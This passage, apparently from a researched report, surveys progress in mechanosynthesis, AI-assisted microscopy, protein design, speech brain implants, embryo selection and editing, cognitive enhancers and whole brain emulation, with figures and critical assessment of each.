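| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The chance that all four operations succeed is about 70% (0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84), and the product contains eight carbon atoms. The individual rates cover only sites that were ready for the operation, so they exclude any failures in preparing the site or uncapping the molecule. The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs, or 18 atoms. Single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

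Bond strengths alone would not have predicted this success. Cowie and colleagues calculated 5.20 electronvolts for the carbon-germanium bond and 5.14 for the carbon-silicon bond, a difference within the usual error of such calculations, so the carbon might equally have come away with the tool. A simulation of the whole movement did lead to the right product, but only the experiment could show how often this would happen. This is a small example of why simulation may not replace much laboratory work.

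In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on silicon without a hydrogen coating. The original molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then made a version with shorter legs and with the germanium replaced by carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can provide. These 163 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. Blue and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change of one atom, although the shorter legs may have contributed.

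The new tool carved an L-shape by removing about ten silicon atoms. One push left a stray silicon atom on the surface. The team saw it in the next picture and picked it up with another molecule. A factory could tolerate a fairly high error rate if it could find and repair mistakes in this way.

These pictures show electron density, not chemical formulas, so the researchers identify their products by comparing each picture with a simulated one and with the change in the tool that made the product. The evidence is fairly good for the carbon pair. The company's own researchers also report making that pair on silicon by a different method, stripping the hydrogen from acetylene with electrons, though they were still writing up that work. The evidence is weaker for the four-carbon chain, which nobody had reported before. The real picture lacks one feature of the simulated chain, and Cowie and colleagues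 attribute this to limited resolution.

No outside group appears to have repeated the work yet. The essay *Mechanosynthesis*, from a cryonics website, lists independent replication as an open question. A conference abstract on the same tools, by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, describes the hydrogen paper as "submitted for peer review". In June 2026, Thanabalasingam called the work "recently published" in the talk *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*. Everyone who signed the companion paper works or has worked for the company, which keeps the underlying data proprietary. Several hundred recorded operations make a fluke unlikely, but everyone at the company could still be misreading the images in the same way.

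AI seems to have contributed almost nothing to this work. The researchers designed their molecules with ordinary quantum chemistry and made the probes with standard chip-making methods. The only use of AI that Blue and colleagues mention is asking Microsoft Copilot for mock peer reviews of their draft. The company also began long before language models were useful. People can therefore get as far as controlled mechanosynthesis without AI, given about seventeen years and tens of millions of dollars.

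### From 18 atoms to a gram

One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, or 2.5 × 10²² pairs. Placing one pair involves choosing a molecule, uncapping it, aligning it, pushing several times, taking an image after each push, and checking the result. If each placement takes half an hour, one microscope would need 1.4 × 10¹⁸ years to place a gram of carbon, about a hundred million times the age of the universe. It would also use up roughly 20 grams of tool molecules, since each delivers its two carbon atoms only once.

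This microscope would only have to build the first machine capable of making others, not products by the gram. Those would come from a nanofactory with trillions of devices, each working about a billion times faster than the microscope. If the first machine had a million atoms, an invented figure that is perhaps too low, one microscope would need 500,000 operations and about 29 years to build it. Ten microscopes could do it in about three years. Labour on that scale is expensive but not absurd, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

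Errors are a bigger problem. Across all four operations in the table, 327 of 351 attempts succeeded. At that rate, the 500,000 placements for the million-atom machine would include about 34,000 failures, and the researchers would have to notice and repair each one that mattered. To have an even chance of making every placement without a failure, they would need an error rate of about 1.4 in a million.

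They would also need many more reactions. CBN Nano Technologies can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, place carbon pairs and extend a pair into a short chain, all on silicon. It has not made a ring, a branch or a solid block of carbon. A machine needs stiff parts that slide or turn against each other, and these would have to be detached from the surface where they grew. The tool molecules would need reloading.

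Freitas set out a route to a nanofactory in several 2025 reports, including one on a "molecular workstation". Wang says the workstation would start with an ordinary-sized probe microscope and would need positioning to within trillionths of a metre, a small set of tools for adding and removing atoms, clean building sites, and reactions that work without a voltage. Wang estimates that the company's papers demonstrate or strongly imply 60–70% of the early requirements. Wang is an investor, and the estimate gives every requirement equal weight, regardless of difficulty. Wang also says the work is weaker on diamond surfaces and on combining several tools in one workstation, which are probably among the harder parts.

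### What a critic got right in 2023

In 2023 a computational physicist examined Yudkowsky's scenario of self-copying molecular machines on an online forum, after asking Philip Moriarty about the experiments. Moriarty had been the Nanofactory Collaboration's only experimental partner. His team spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images, because diamond surfaces are hard to prepare and a damaged microscope tip is hard to restore on them. The team then switched to silicon and had more success. The physicist concluded that years of calculations about placing carbon on diamond had been of no practical use, and that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was fairly dead.

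The critic had looked for activity in published papers, but CBN Nano Technologies was working in near-total secrecy. The long gap in publications after about 2013 therefore looked like abandonment, when the research had moved into a company. This could happen again, so a lack of publications is poor evidence that nobody is making progress.

The 2026 results answer one of the critic's technical doubts by showing that a tool can release its carbon pair. In an early simulation, a germanium tool failed to leave its carbon pair on diamond four times out of five, and the critic found a later simulation with perfect results hard to believe. The Ottawa tool also holds a carbon pair on germanium, and it releases the pair more than nine times out of ten. But it uses one germanium atom where the earlier design had two, and it works on silicon, so the results don't show that the original design would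 have worked on diamond.

A second worry was that the tools would react with one another or with stray hydrogen. Iodine caps prevent this until each tool is in use, and the molecules are spaced apart on a very cold surface in a vacuum. In nine of the 351 operations, the tool still took a hydrogen atom from beside the target. The problem would return if a factory had to pack many uncapped tools closely together.

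Moriarty had pointed out that no one had assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, since nearly all the work involved sliding atoms and molecules across a surface. He thought routinely picking up an atom and putting it down again would be much harder. His group's review, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, now includes metal clusters built atom by atom through transfer from the tip. The four-carbon chains barely add a second layer of construction and fall well short of a machine part.

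The work in Ottawa does not address the critic's largest objections, which are that a self-copying machine needs a supply of raw material, a source of energy, and a way to run huge numbers of tools at once. The critic guessed that at the 2023 pace, nanofactories would take at least sixty years, if they ever came. One successful early step is a reason to shorten that guess somewhat, but it is weak evidence of how long the later steps will take.

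### AI at the microscope

The critic also expected AI to speed up some of the laboratory work, while people still had to prepare samples and find out what had gone wrong. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, tested almost exactly this in October. They gave language models control of a conventional STM and asked them to repair a damaged metal tip. An expert normally does this by trial and error, often for hours, tapping the tip on the surface or sending a voltage pulse through it. The same pulse can sharpen a tip or ruin it, and in one run two identical pulses had opposite effects.

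A human expert first taught the system how to prepare a tip. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then prepared one without help in 71 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 prepared another in 116 minutes on a microscope with a jammed positioning motor. An expert checked and approved both tips. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed with the same instructions and the same jam. Each model had only one run in this comparison, but the results suggest that better models are more useful for this task.

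The failures are more informative about how far AI could speed up the research. When the motor first jammed, nobody told the agent, which guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and commanded it to move further. Later, three commands of 2,000 steps each moved the tip a total of only 6.5 nanometres. In another test, the researchers secretly bent the tip, and the agent never worked out why it could not get a sharp image. The human expert who took over could not get one either, so better reasoning may not have been enough.

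The clearest case of a human bottleneck is a run that failed after 222 minutes because every place the tip could reach was dirty. The agent correctly gave up, since it had no way to move the sample. A person turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, and the agent finished 29 minutes later. A motor on the holder would have solved this, so some human bottlenecks exist only because the equipment lacks a part that a laboratory could buy or build.

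AI can also move molecules. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that finds molecules in an STM image and uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to choose how to drag each one. The system built an artificial version of graphene's honeycomb pattern. Dragging molecules into a pattern is easier than making bonds between chosen atoms, but much of the procedure is the same.

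CBN Nano Technologies avoids most of the tip problem by heating its silicon probe, which gives a clean, flat end at least a dozen times in a row. AI would therefore probably help it less with preparing tips than with running its long cycles of pushing and checking and designing new tools. Replacing germanium with carbon and shortening the legs turned an unreliable tool into one with no recorded failures. If AI could predict such effects, chemists would have to make and test fewer molecules. These uses of AI don't require AGI, though AGI would presumably do them better.

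### Proteins that AI designs

In 1981, Drexler proposed making the first molecular machines from designed proteins. The obstacle was predicting a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends on how the chain folds. Because there are 20 common kinds of amino acid, a chain of only 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and the great majority do not fold into anything useful.

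AlphaFold and similar programs learned to predict how proteins fold by training on the many structures that biologists had already measured, and on related proteins from different species. If two positions in a chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. These programs predict a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas a designer needs to find a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape.

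Generative models do most protein design. During training, a diffusion model receives real protein structures with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To design a new protein, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, while the designer specifies whatever the protein must contain, such as a pocket for a particular molecule. Another program chooses amino acids that should fold into the resulting shape, and a structure predictor checks whether they are likely to. Biologists then order DNA for the best candidates, put it into bacteria, and test the proteins the bacteria make.

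Designed proteins have begun to perform some of the functions of machine parts. In 2022, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington made protein axles and rings that fit together and turn, although random thermal motion turned them in both directions. In 2025, the same laboratory reported new enzymes that cut ester bonds, and Tanja Kortemme's laboratory in San Francisco reported a protein that switches between two chosen shapes. Enzymes, switches and bearings are useful parts, but each counts as a success without being assembled into anything larger.

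DNA is easier to design than proteins because its bases pair by simple rules. Since 2006, researchers have folded long strands into chosen shapes using hundreds of short ones, a method called DNA origami. In 2022 a group in Munich made a DNA rotor that turns in one direction in an alternating electric field. Researchers designed these structures with conventional software, so among soft machines, only those made of protein needed AI to advance.

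### What "unblocked" leaves to do

Drexler's claim in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* fairly describes protein design. Biologists can now specify a shape and often get a protein that has it, which was rarely possible before. He admits that "the chain of required developments remains long", and the next step is a protein machine that guides a reaction the way the Ottawa microscope does. It would have to hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen site, release it and return for another, all under outside control.

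Proteins are poor at holding things still. Heat shakes the end of an arm by a typical distance of

√(*k*ᴮ*T* ÷ *K*),

where *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *K* is the arm's stiffness. A solid protein rod 10 nanometres long and 5 thick has a stiffness of around 0.3 newtons per metre, if one assumes a typical value for the material. At room temperature its end would wander by about 0.12 nanometres, nearly the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A diamond rod of the same size would wander by less than 0.01. Drexler wants reactive molecules to come together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, so the protein arm is on the edge of failure.

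Designers can compensate for this softness. Halving the arm's length makes it eight times stiffer, and an enzyme's pocket can hold a molecule from several sides. Soft machines in cells can also be fast and accurate. A bacterial ribosome adds roughly 20 amino acids a second, with only one mistake in several thousand, which makes it tens of thousands of times faster than the half-hour microscope cycle and far more accurate. But a ribosome makes only one kind of chain, works in water, and lets the chain fold by itself.

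AlphaFold removed an obstacle to designing the first generation of molecular machines. It does not resolve Jones's doubt about the next step, whether these soft machines could ever build hard ones. A designed protein that added atoms to a growing crystal at places chosen by its operators would be convincing evidence that they could. Today's designed enzymes, switches and bearings do not do this.

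Protein design and microscope-based assembly have almost opposite strengths. A tank of bacteria can make a gram of a medium-sized designed protein, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ identical copies, but its operators do not control individual molecules. The microscope can place carbon at a chosen atomic site, but it makes only one product at a time. AI has mostly helped with protein design, where it could learn from a huge public collection of measured structures. It has far less to learn from in the microscope work, because CBN Nano Technologies has recorded only hundreds of operations and keeps its data private.

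## Studies of brain enhancement, with and without AI

Research on brain implants depends on AI far more than research on mechanosynthesis does. Every leading speech implant uses a learned decoder, a neural network that researchers train to translate brain activity into words. These devices restore lost abilities, and can do so very well without enhancing anyone. An implant that lets a paralysed man communicate at 56 words a minute instead of 6 changes his life, but it would be slower than ordinary speech for a healthy person, who talks at about 150 words a minute.

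### How an implant turns brain activity into words

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe his use of it over nearly two years. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. He can no longer speak clearly, but the neurons there still fire when he tries. The system then works in four steps:

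1. Each electrode picks up the voltage near its tip. Software counts the spikes, brief jumps in voltage that occur when a nearby neuron fires, and measures the strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur. With 256 electrodes, this gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the latest numbers to estimate how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 speech sounds of American English, or none of them.
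3. A language model, built from statistics about which words tend to follow which, searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit both the sounds and normal English.
4. When he stops, a large language model helps to pick the best candidate. The computer displays the sentence and can speak it in a synthetic copy of the voice he had before he fell ill.

To train the network, the researchers showed him sentences on a screen and asked him to try to say them, which gave them brain activity paired with the right words. Sentences he later confirmed as correct became extra training data. Because neural signals drift from day to day, the software keeps retraining the network in the background while he talks.

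Other implants decode attempted hand movements. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a typing system in which each letter corresponds to one finger moving up, moving down or curling. The user attempts the movement for each letter, and a decoder and a language model turn the attempts into text.

The language model supplies information that did not come from the user's brain. If the network can't distinguish an attempted "pat" from "bat", the language model may be able to choose between them using the surrounding words. This works well for ordinary sentences but less well for unexpected ones. One of the man's sentences was wrongly decoded as a request for access to "the premium waters for the anna doll".

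### Speeds and errors

The man with ALS used his implant for more than 3,800 hours, communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute with it, compared with 6.3 using a head-controlled mouse.

Card and colleagues report a word accuracy above 99% for prompted sentences that their participant tried to say aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed prompted sentences silently, which he found less tiring, his speed rose to about 50 words a minute and accuracy fell to 96.5%. In everyday use, however, 53% of his sentences came out entirely right at the first attempt. These sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were independent, roughly one word in seventeen was wrong (0.943^10.7 ≈ 0.53). He rated 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself.

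Neuralink, the brain-implant company Elon Musk founded in 2016, announced a faster result in October 2026. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) points out that Neuralink has not published a full paper or disclosed whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was free to choose the words. A team in San Francisco had already reached 78 words a minute in 2023.

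Typing implants are slower but accurate. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, which is about as accurate as able-bodied typing. An earlier implant that decoded attempted handwriting reached 90 characters a minute.

| Method | People | Words per minute | Words wrong |
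|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant of Card and colleagues, prompted, voiced | 1 | 31 | Under 1% |
| The same implant, prompted, silent | 1 | 50 | 3.5% |
| The same implant, everyday use | 1 | 56 | Roughly 6% |
| Neuralink's speech implant, as IT之家 reports it | 1 | 75 | 5.8% |
| Typing implant, faster user, from Brown University | 1 | 22 | 1.6% |
| Ordinary typing on a keyboard | – | About 50 | Varies |
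| Ordinary conversation | – | About 150 | Very few |

Dictating to a phone therefore lets a healthy adult communicate, without surgery, about twice as fast as the best of these implants. The implants are now faster than ordinary typing, but people who can type can usually dictate instead.

Cursor control comes closest to exceeding the normal range. Researchers measure it in bits per second, a score that rises with the number of on-screen targets and the speed of selection, and falls with mistakes. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's claim that several participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of able-bodied people using a mouse. One passed 10 within his first week. Even if independent tests confirm this, moving a pointer slightly faster would add very little to most intellectual work, because people spend far more time deciding what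 to do than moving the pointer.

For some tasks, the implant works less well than an eye-tracking camera, which requires no surgery. Card and colleagues compared how well the man could control a cursor with the camera and with the implant, which he used by imagining hand movements. The eye tracker did better on a grid of 36 large squares, at 2.6 bits per second against 1.7, but the implant did much better on a grid of 196 smaller squares, at 2.9 against 0.8.

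### Better decoders or better electrodes

*Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, gives the same man's earlier accuracy as 97.5%, with the same 256 electrodes. His accuracy later reached 99.2%, so the share of wrong words fell by about two-thirds. A better network was probably not the only reason, since Card and colleagues had collected far more training data by then and did not formally test the new decoder against the old one.

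In 2023, a Stanford team decoded another ALS patient's speech at 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of words wrong. When the team ran the same recordings through an improved language model, the error rate fell to 17.4%. This comparison is cleaner because only the software changed, so the whole gain came from it.

The number of electrodes also matters. The Stanford team estimated that doubling it would multiply the error rate by about 0.57. Its system relied mainly on 128 electrodes and the later one has 256, so by that estimate the extra electrodes would cut the error rate from 23.8% to about 13.6%. Better decoding probably explains much of the remaining fall to 2.5%, but the two systems also differed in their training data, electrode placement and patients.

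The man's speed in everyday use depended less on either. It rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 as he switched from trying to voice his words to mouthing them silently. A perfect decoder would remove the remaining errors, but he still could not communicate faster than he could attempt to speak.

AI has therefore contributed a great deal to these implants, though the AI was not very advanced. Card and colleagues trained their decoder in 24 to 36 hours on a single gaming graphics card. Improved software also cut the daily calibration of the user's cursor from about 17 minutes to 9. Brain-computer interfaces that restore speech do not require AGI, and their accuracy on prompted sentences is already so high that AGI could improve it only slightly.

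### Companies that want to go beyond medicine

Neuralink's long-term aim is to connect healthy people to AI. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of the first person to receive its implant, describes how a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026. So far, all its results in people concern restoring lost abilities. Its next planned device has the same purpose and would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. Musk expects the picture to start at very low resolution and eventually surpass natural sight, but the company was still waiting for permission to begin a trial of the device.

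A rival, Paradromics, announced in September 2026 that the first user of its fully implanted device could choose her own words and hold a phone conversation with her grandchildren. The company gave no speed or overall error rate, but it reported distinct patterns of brain activity when she imagined speaking without trying to move. If decoders could follow imagined speech reliably, users might no longer need to attempt mouth movements, which limit the speed of present systems.

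Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It hopes to use engineered molecules instead of electrodes and to exchange signals with the molecules by ultrasound, which reaches deep into tissue. One co-founder, Mikhail Shapiro, had previously engineered cells to make gas-filled protein shells that show up on ultrasound scans. At its launch Merge had a research plan but no results in people. Its approach has more in common with designed proteins than with Drexler's rigid machines. OpenAI's investment is a small counterexample to the idea that AI only draws money away from the other two fields.

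Subsense, which Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, comes closer than any other company to combining all three technologies in its stated aims. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a plan in which users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company calls itself "AI-native" (Subsense, 2026) and, according to *Subsense* (Chowdhry, 2026), intends to treat Parkinson's disease before selling a consumer device for communicating with AI.

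Subsense has raised $27 million and done some experiments on mice, but the cap it showed at the September event was a non-working mock-up. Its nanoparticles are a long way from molecular nanotechnology. They are tiny pieces of material that respond to a field, which puts them in Jones's "incremental" category. Success would show that fine particles can help connect brains and computers, but would provide little evidence about nanofactories or Kurzweil's nanobots, which would have to carry working machinery.

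Advocates often justify these plans by pointing to the slowness of keyboards and screens, which Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, calls "the bandwidth problem". Measurements so far give this argument little support, because the fastest implants carry words out of the brain at half the speed of ordinary speech. Bostrom's objection that the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere also remains unanswered, since no trial has tested whether a faster connection makes anyone think better. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, likewise discuss enhancement by implant as a future possibility, separate from current medical uses.

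### Choosing embryos

Parents can already pay for embryo selection explicitly aimed at higher intelligence. The size of the gain depends on how well a polygenic score distinguishes between siblings. In 2018, Lee and colleagues analysed the DNA of 1.1 million people and produced scores that accounted for 7% to 10% of the variation in cognitive performance, a correlation of about 0.3.

That figure comes from comparing unrelated people, who differ in their homes as well as their genes. Parents who pass on variants associated with long schooling also tend to provide more books and better schools, so the apparent genetic effect in a score can partly reflect upbringing. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. In 2022, Howe and colleagues compared about 178,000 siblings and found that genetic effects on cognitive ability were about a fifth smaller within families than between them. For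 years of schooling, the effects were smaller by nearly half.

Reducing a correlation of 0.3 by a fifth gives 0.24. With the same division by √2 for siblings as in the earlier calculation, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about

1.54 × 0.24 × 15 ÷ √2 ≈ 3.9 IQ points.

Companies advertise larger gains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that managers at Heliospect Genomics, a US start-up, had told a prospective client that the company's methods could add more than six IQ points, at a price of up to $50,000 for testing 100 embryos. Gaining six points by selecting from ten embryos would require a within-family correlation of about 0.37 between the genetic score and IQ. Herasight, which began selling its service openly in 2025, has reported roughly that correlation in its own tests on siblings. The claimed gain is plausible, but parents will not be able to verify it for their own child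 because they cannot know what IQ the other embryos would have had.

Other companies offer cheaper or narrower services. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics began offering to compare embryos on IQ, among many other traits, for about $6,000. Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo to sequence the genome and report disease risks, but did not offer IQ predictions. US law allowed these services. British clinics may not choose embryos by polygenic score, but some patients have sent their embryos' genetic data to companies abroad.

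AI has contributed little to the accuracy of these predictions. Researchers estimate the weight of each variant with fairly conventional statistics. The main improvement has come from larger samples, as work on educational attainment shows:

| Year of study | People | Variation in schooling that the score explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 0.1 million | About 2% |
| 2018 | 1.1 million | 11–13% |
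| 2022 | 3 million | 12–16% |

The last time the sample nearly tripled, the gain was small. Most of the genetic variation in traits like this one seems to come from variants whose effects add up, so a neural network benefits little from its ability to find complicated interactions that a weighted sum misses.

For intelligence, a shortage of good measurements is a larger obstacle. Many of the largest studies use very short tests. In UK Biobank, a health study of half a million people, the main reasoning test has 13 questions and lasts two minutes. An AI, probably even one short of AGI, could cheaply give a million volunteers a much better test, but someone would still have to recruit them and persuade them to share their DNA.

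### Editing embryos

In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, the first known children from edited embryos. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Most countries with rules on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo prohibit it. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries did so, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has since late 2015 barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for trials of the procedure.

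Embryo editing also faces technical obstacles. Standard CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA, and in 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University found that embryos often lost part or all of the cut chromosome. Newer editors change single DNA letters without cutting both strands. Raising intelligence by one standard deviation would still take around 100 successful changes, whereas He Jiankui attempted to alter one gene. An edit may also take effect in only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can't test every cell without destroying the embryo.

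Editing also requires knowing which variants affect the brain, which embryo selection does not. A polygenic score can work well with variants that sit near the ones that matter, because people inherit DNA in long stretches, but editing a neighbouring variant would achieve nothing. AI may help more with editing than it has with prediction. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, estimates how changing a letter of DNA would alter the activity of nearby genes. In 2024 the company Profluent used a language model trained on proteins to design a gene editor that worked in human cells.

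In 2025 a start-up called Preventive announced $30 million for research into whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease. Its research could also make enhancement easier, since both would use the same tools. But a rare disease often has one known genetic cause, so learning to prevent one would leave most of the work on intelligence undone.

### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Stimulants are the best-studied drugs for cognitive enhancement. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials in which healthy adults took a single dose before doing mental tests. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear overall effect. On an IQ scale, the two gains would be about three points and just under two, though most of the trials measured abilities such as attention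 and recall, not IQ. The gains last only until the drug wears off, whereas Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points, apparently for good.

Higher scores on short tests may not carry over to difficult work. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers stimulants and then asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag of limited capacity. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but chose their moves less well and did not get better results. Research is more like this problem than like a test of attention, so the finding counts against using these drugs to speed up science. The drugs might still help someone who has missed a night's sleep, but that is closer to restoring normal function than to enhancing it.

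Electrical stimulation through the scalp has an even weaker record. In the most common method, researchers pass a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the head. Horvath and colleagues pooled single-session studies in 2015 and found no reliable effect on the thinking of healthy adults. Dedoncker and colleagues combined studies of stimulation over one frontal area in 2016 and found that healthy people responded faster by about a tenth of a standard deviation but no more accurately.

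Stimulation inside the skull can do more, and AI has helped. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A program learned to recognise from each patient's brain activity when they were likely to forget the word on the screen. Stimulating the side of the brain at those moments raised recall by 15%. The patients' epilepsy may have impaired their memories, so the experiment is better evidence of repair than of enhancement. Remembering more words from a list is also only one part of general ability.

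### Whether anything works in healthy adults

No study has yet shown that a technique produces a lasting rise in the general ability of healthy adults, partly because few studies have been large enough to detect a small one. A two-group trial needs about 16/*d*² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group, and many stimulation studies have had about twenty. Small gains could therefore exist undetected, and some of the small gains reported are probably chance findings.

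Large gains would be much harder to miss. A trial with about 150 people per group would probably detect a drug that raised IQ by five points, a third of a standard deviation. Millions of people have taken stimulants and many other drugs that act on the brain, so if one of them made healthy adults much cleverer, someone would probably have noticed by now.

Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued that if a simple chemical change could make people cleverer without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. But they added that a brain that burned more energy would have endangered people short of food and need not be dangerous now. The best drugs to look for would therefore be those whose drawbacks modern life has made tolerable. An AGI with good models of the brain could narrow that search, but the drugs would still need long safety trials.

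Regulatory permission matters as much as biology for brain implants. For the first 281 days after his operation, the man in Card and colleagues' trial could use his system only when a researcher was present, and he averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. The FDA then allowed his carers to set it up, and the average rose to 9.5 hours. Healthy volunteers face a stricter limit because regulators weigh the risk of brain surgery against the expected benefit, and someone who can already talk and type has almost nothing to gain from today's devices. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in its speech study, whose main measure is how many are harmed by the device or operation within a year.

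AI could relax some of these limits indirectly. Better decoders extract more information from each electrode, so a future device might need fewer electrodes or could leave them outside the brain, and a safer device would be easier to justify for healthy people. But better decoders cannot shorten the year of waiting for side effects, and they would not give healthy people a reason to have the operation until somebody found an implant that improved thinking as well as communication.

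## Brain scanning and emulation, where the three technologies meet

Whole brain emulation would need data on all of a person's roughly 86 billion neurons and the synapses that connect them, whereas a speech implant records from a few hundred points in one part of the brain. Emulation would start with a human brain, might need nanotechnology to measure it, and would produce software that could do the work of an AGI. The three steps are scanning the brain, building a working model from the scan and running the model, and each may need something different from AI or nanotechnology.

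An emulation has to behave like the original brain, and for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that it had none. The report calls the imitation a simulation, and reserves "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail.

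### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out what each step would require. Its main hypothesis is that people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need a list of its parts, a map of the connections, and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours.

Emulation can work only if there is a level of detail below which differences don't affect the result. Someone who emulates an old computer can ignore the currents inside its chips, because only the ones and zeros matter. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, the smallest eddies affect the largest ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such cut-off. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the cut-off between levels 4 and 6 on an eleven-level scale. The table gives the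 roadmap's estimates for running a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 |

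The first figure seems to be wrong, since 10¹⁵ synapses with ten calculations each, a thousand times a second, come to 10¹⁹ calculations per second. The error is small compared with the gap of about a millionfold or more between levels 4 and 6. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022, so today's machines may be almost able to emulate a human brain or fall far short, depending on how much detail the emulation needs.

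For the scan, technicians would preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices 50 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the participants wanted each pixel to cover 5 by 5 nanometres. A human brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ boxes of that size. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 electron beams each, reading a million boxes per second per beam. If only a tenth of the brain needed full resolution, the imaging would take

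1.1 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1,000 × 1,000 × 10⁶) = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about three and a half years.

Nanotechnology is optional in this plan. Merkle had proposed using a vast number of tiny machines to take a brain apart atom by atom and record where everything was. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this would probably require more complex technology than building things atom by atom, but they expected molecular nanotechnology to offer faster ways to scan if it came early. They also thought that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience, and therefore emulation, while removing some of the reasons for wanting an emulation.

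### Eth's case for tiny probes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, doubted that slices of dead brain could ever supply enough information for emulation. Besides adding up incoming signals and firing, neurons process information within their branches and communicate through about ten common neurotransmitters and some 200 rarer chemicals. Some signals spread through the fluid between cells, and others pass through local electric fields. Much of this happens at the nanometre scale, and an electron microscope shows only the structure that remains after death. MRI can observe a whole living brain, but far too coarsely, and a fine electrode can follow only a few cells.

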